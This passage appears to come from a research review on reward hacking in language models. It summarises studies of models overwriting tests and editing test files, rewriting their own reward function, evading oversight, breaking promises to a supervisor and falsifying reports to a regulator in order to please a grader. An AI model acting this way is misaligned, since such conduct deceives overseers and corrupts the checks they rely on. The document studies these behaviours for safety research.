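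In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of exploit, but they too found it harder than expected to elicit hacking with reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another. In their supervised experiments, the GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily, so Yudelson and Ivanov's results for GPT-OSS may overstate how easily other models would learn to hack.

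Supplying the knowledge might also change what a model learns from hacking. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about hacking could lead a model to treat it as a single trait, perhaps that of a malicious character, whereas a model that discovers hacks one by one might learn them only as useful skills. This would help explain why Anthropic found much wider misbehaviour after training Claude to hack. But Anthropic also found this misbehaviour when it gave the knowledge only in the prompt, so the documents cannot be necessary.

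### Measuring whose preference a model follows

None of these tests measures reward-seeking directly, because a model can hack out of habit. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a more direct method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

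If the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an obedient one behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers gave models false beliefs about the grader. They fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated the false belief as fact, because a capable model might disbelieve a claim stated in the prompt or recognize it as a test. The documents described what various parties preferred but never how AI models behaved, so that a model could not simply copy behavior it had read about.

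One belief alone would not be enough. Suppose a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and starts to write them. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like them too. The researchers therefore set the grader against a second party with the opposite preference. They trained one copy of the model to believe that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy to believe the reverse. The grader gap is

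$$\text{grader gap}=R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

Here $f$ is the feature, such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other party, and the subscripts show what each prefers. $R$ is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. If both copies follow the users, the gap is negative.

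Differences in percentage points can mislead near 0% or 100%, where a rate has little room to move. For many comparisons, Højmark and colleagues therefore convert each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln\big(R/(1-R)\big)$, before subtracting. A rise from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5, while a rise from 98% to 99% roughly doubles them.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks it worked for two versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader.

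### The gap grows during training

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints (saved copies) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three aspects of programming style in 14 sets of tasks, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over all tasks, the grader gap grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones against all three rivals. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing the documents, those gaps should have grown too.

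The researchers also tested a choice that matters more than style. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. One copy of each checkpoint believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy believed the reverse. The table shows the grader gap for this choice and the results for two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack programming tasks.

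| Model and choice | Gap at the earlier stage | Gap at the later stage |
|---|---|---|
| o3, breaking a promise (early and late checkpoints) | 16 points | 78 points |
| GPT-OSS 120b, comprehensions (before and after hacking training) | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, comprehensions (before and after hacking training) | 2 points | 15 points |

The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The change of belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken its promise nearly as often before it read any of the documents, so most of the difference came from copies that became honest once they believed that the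 grader rewarded honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second test, of whether the model would falsify reports to a regulator.

This is the best evidence so far for Christiano's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen reward-seeking. A researcher who had studied the model earlier commented that successful hacking remained very rare across its training environments over the period examined. If that holds for the whole run, the model became more sensitive to its grader mainly while earning reward by acceptable means. But the evidence comes from one run of one model, and the growth was smaller and less certain in two of the four main sets of tasks.

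A reader's comment on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a forum version of the study, suggests that this motive arose when reinforcement learning strengthened concepts the model already had from pretraining, which is close to Turner's revision for pretrained models. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic described most of the changes as superficial, such as fewer of the stylistic habits that graders encourage.

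None of the behaviour in the table is reward tampering. Using a comprehension to please a grader does not change the reward process, and neither does breaking a promise to a supervisor who has no part in the scoring. A model could have a grader gap of 100 points without treating its grader as something it can alter. The gap measures a motive, which is one condition for tampering, but it does not measure whether the model would act on that motive by interfering with the grader.

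The two models that Redwood Research trained had already tampered, because they had learned to modify the files that tested their work. Højmark and colleagues infer from these models' larger gaps that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models in a similar way, infer that theirs had acquired a set of tricks. The two conclusions can be reconciled, since a model may be willing to pursue reward when it knows how and still be poor at discovering new ways to get it. The documents told the models what the grader would reward, whereas in many of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments the models had to find out for themselves.

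### The tomato world, in text

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the worlds that Leike and colleagues built for small agents into text and tested four language models on them without further training. The prompt showed the grid, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves. The researchers left out the task and the reward to avoid prompting the models to recall a published test.

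Only the tomato-watering world offers a chance to tamper, through a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the average reward each model appeared to earn there over 50 steps, and the average hidden score for tomatoes that were really watered.

| Model | Apparent reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
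| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Three of the four models must have spent time under the bucket, although nobody had trained them in this world. This had the effect of tampering, but it's weak evidence that the models had worked out how to tamper. They did not know what earned reward, and may have walked onto an unfamiliar symbol just to see what it was. Similarly, in another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking walked into a tile that could shut it down because it mistook the tile for an object to collect.

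In the other worlds, the models could only game the specification. One was a boat race in which the agent earns reward for crossing arrows in the right direction, while the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over a single arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to and reached a hidden score of 48. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9 to 22.

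### Competence that narrows exploration

Çağatan and Zhao also trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using the policy-gradient method GRPO. They used four of the worlds but not the tomato world, so these results concern gaming and ordinary failure. In the boat race, models of every size learned to move back and forth over an arrow. The two largest reached an apparent reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero.

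The researchers attribute this to a lack of exploration. A small agent that starts with random weights wanders, but a language model can read the grid and go straight to the nearest reward. Training then reinforces that choice before the model has sampled anything better. The researchers tried giving credit to individual steps, encouraging exploration in the prompt and showing the model more of its own history, but none of these changed the outcome. A mild bonus for varied output did not help, and a stronger bonus made the models incoherent.

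A lack of exploration cannot fully explain these results. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 when it completed laps in the boat race, only 2 more than the trained models earned by going back and forth, so a trained model that sampled laps would have gained little by switching to them. In another environment, the supervisor is sometimes absent, and taking a shortcut then does not reduce the visible reward. More exploration would not have given the models a reason to avoid the shortcut at those times.

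The clearest case of missed exploration is a world where an agent has to cross an island to reach a goal. The visible reward and the hidden score are the same, so the model gains nothing by gaming the reward. The smaller models mistook water for the goal and walked into it, which ended the episode. Because they lost a point for every step, ending quickly scored better than wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. One of the 14-billion-parameter models reached the real goal and earned about 45, close to the maximum. The others failed for the same reason as Turner's raspberry-seeking agent.

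A pretrained model's competence could therefore make tampering either more or less likely. The model might settle on an honest strategy, or a way of gaming the task, without ever trying to tamper. But if it has already learned in pretraining that tests are editable files, it might try editing them first, as GPT-OSS often did.

### Training on minor hacks, testing on serious ones

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises to high-harm reward hacking* (2025) comes closer to keeping one kind of tampering out of training. It uses 8,993 tasks written by another language model. Each prompt tells the model that it is undergoing reinforcement learning, explains exactly how its reward will be calculated and lists the commands it can use. It also makes clear that the available hack is unethical and forbidden.

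Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks in which hacking caused only minor harm. On test tasks in which hacking caused serious harm and the model also had to avoid detection, successful hacking rose from 28% to 78%. In a second experiment, they trained the model only on tasks without oversight, so the training examples contained no evasion of oversight. On test tasks with oversight in which hacking caused serious harm, successful hacking still rose from 23% to 50%.

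Some of this evasion was tampering and some was specification gaming, and the reported percentages combine the two. In one task, a drone earns reward for each fire it detects, and it can light fires and then erase the record that a program checks for misconduct. Lighting a fire is gaming because the fire is real, but erasing the record is tampering because it falsifies an input to the reward. In other tasks, a model could avoid detection by choosing an act that the check did not cover, which is gaming.

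The second experiment still comes closest to showing a model acquire tampering from related behaviour. Its fine-tuning data left out a whole kind of act, yet the model performed that kind of act more than twice as often after fine-tuning. In the multiplication experiment described earlier, by contrast, the model had already sampled every answer.

However, GPT-4.1's training was supervised. It learned from a response that earned the most reward for each task, so it never had to discover a hack by exploration and was never rewarded for its own choices. The original model also evaded oversight in 23% of the tests, so training made an existing behaviour more common. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini showed almost no increase in the second experiment. And because every prompt explained how the reward was calculated, the model needed to infer much less than it would in ordinary training.

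### Tampering in well under one percent of trials

In 2024 Anthropic trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game, then gave them an opportunity to rewrite their own reward function. The models had not been trained to do this, but they still sometimes did it, in well under one percent of trials.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, call it striking that the models tampered with their reward at all. They note that neither retraining the models on honest behaviour nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. They add that the series of tasks was artificial, and that nobody knows how readily such behaviour would emerge in more natural training. Turner emphasises that the models almost never tampered, even though the reward function was obviously open to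 change and the training had pushed them towards changing it. Turner's 2022 argument predicted this.

Uuk and colleagues rated the experiment on whether it measured what it was meant to measure, covered the whole behaviour, and would apply outside the laboratory. They advised caution on all three. They graded both this experiment and reward hacking in general "weakly plausible", the lower of their two positive grades. The grade describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability.

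A low rate of tampering supports Turner's view of the models' goals more than it supports the argument from exploration. If a model tampers in one trial out of 10,000, reward is clearly not its main goal. But over 100,000 training episodes, that model would tamper about ten times on average. The chance of at least one act of tampering would be 99.995%, compared with about 10% at the one-in-a-million rate used earlier. If training rewarded those acts, it could reinforce tampering that generalization had produced only occasionally.

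### Turner's two predictions

These results can be compared with Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning alone will not produce a model that puts reward first. Besides the 70% threshold and the attempt to influence the reward signal, Turner's published criteria require a peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication. Deceiving whoever assigns the reward would count as influencing the signal, but finding an unintended way to complete a task would not.

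GPT-OSS in Yudelson and Ivanov's study comes closest to meeting these conditions, since it learned to overwrite tests through reinforcement learning alone. But its hacking carried over too unevenly across varied tasks to establish a reliable preference. The late o3 checkpoint usually followed its grader when it had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing a task, but it did not interfere with the grader. GPT-4.1 learned from demonstrations, which Turner's conditions exclude. Some readers have questioned how much the distinction matters in practice, since a model in ordinary use usually has no reward signal to overwrite and can still do harm by gaming its instructions.

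The second prediction concerns the cause of such behaviour. To refute it, researchers would have to refute the first prediction and then provide one of three kinds of evidence that Turner would accept. They could repeat the result in a model trained on no text about AI, show with a method already known to be reliable that the behaviour persists after they remove the model's stereotypes of badly behaved AI, or provide a credible analysis showing that the rewards alone produced the behaviour. All the models in these experiments were trained on text about AI before reinforcement learning, and none of the experiments removed what they had learned from it.
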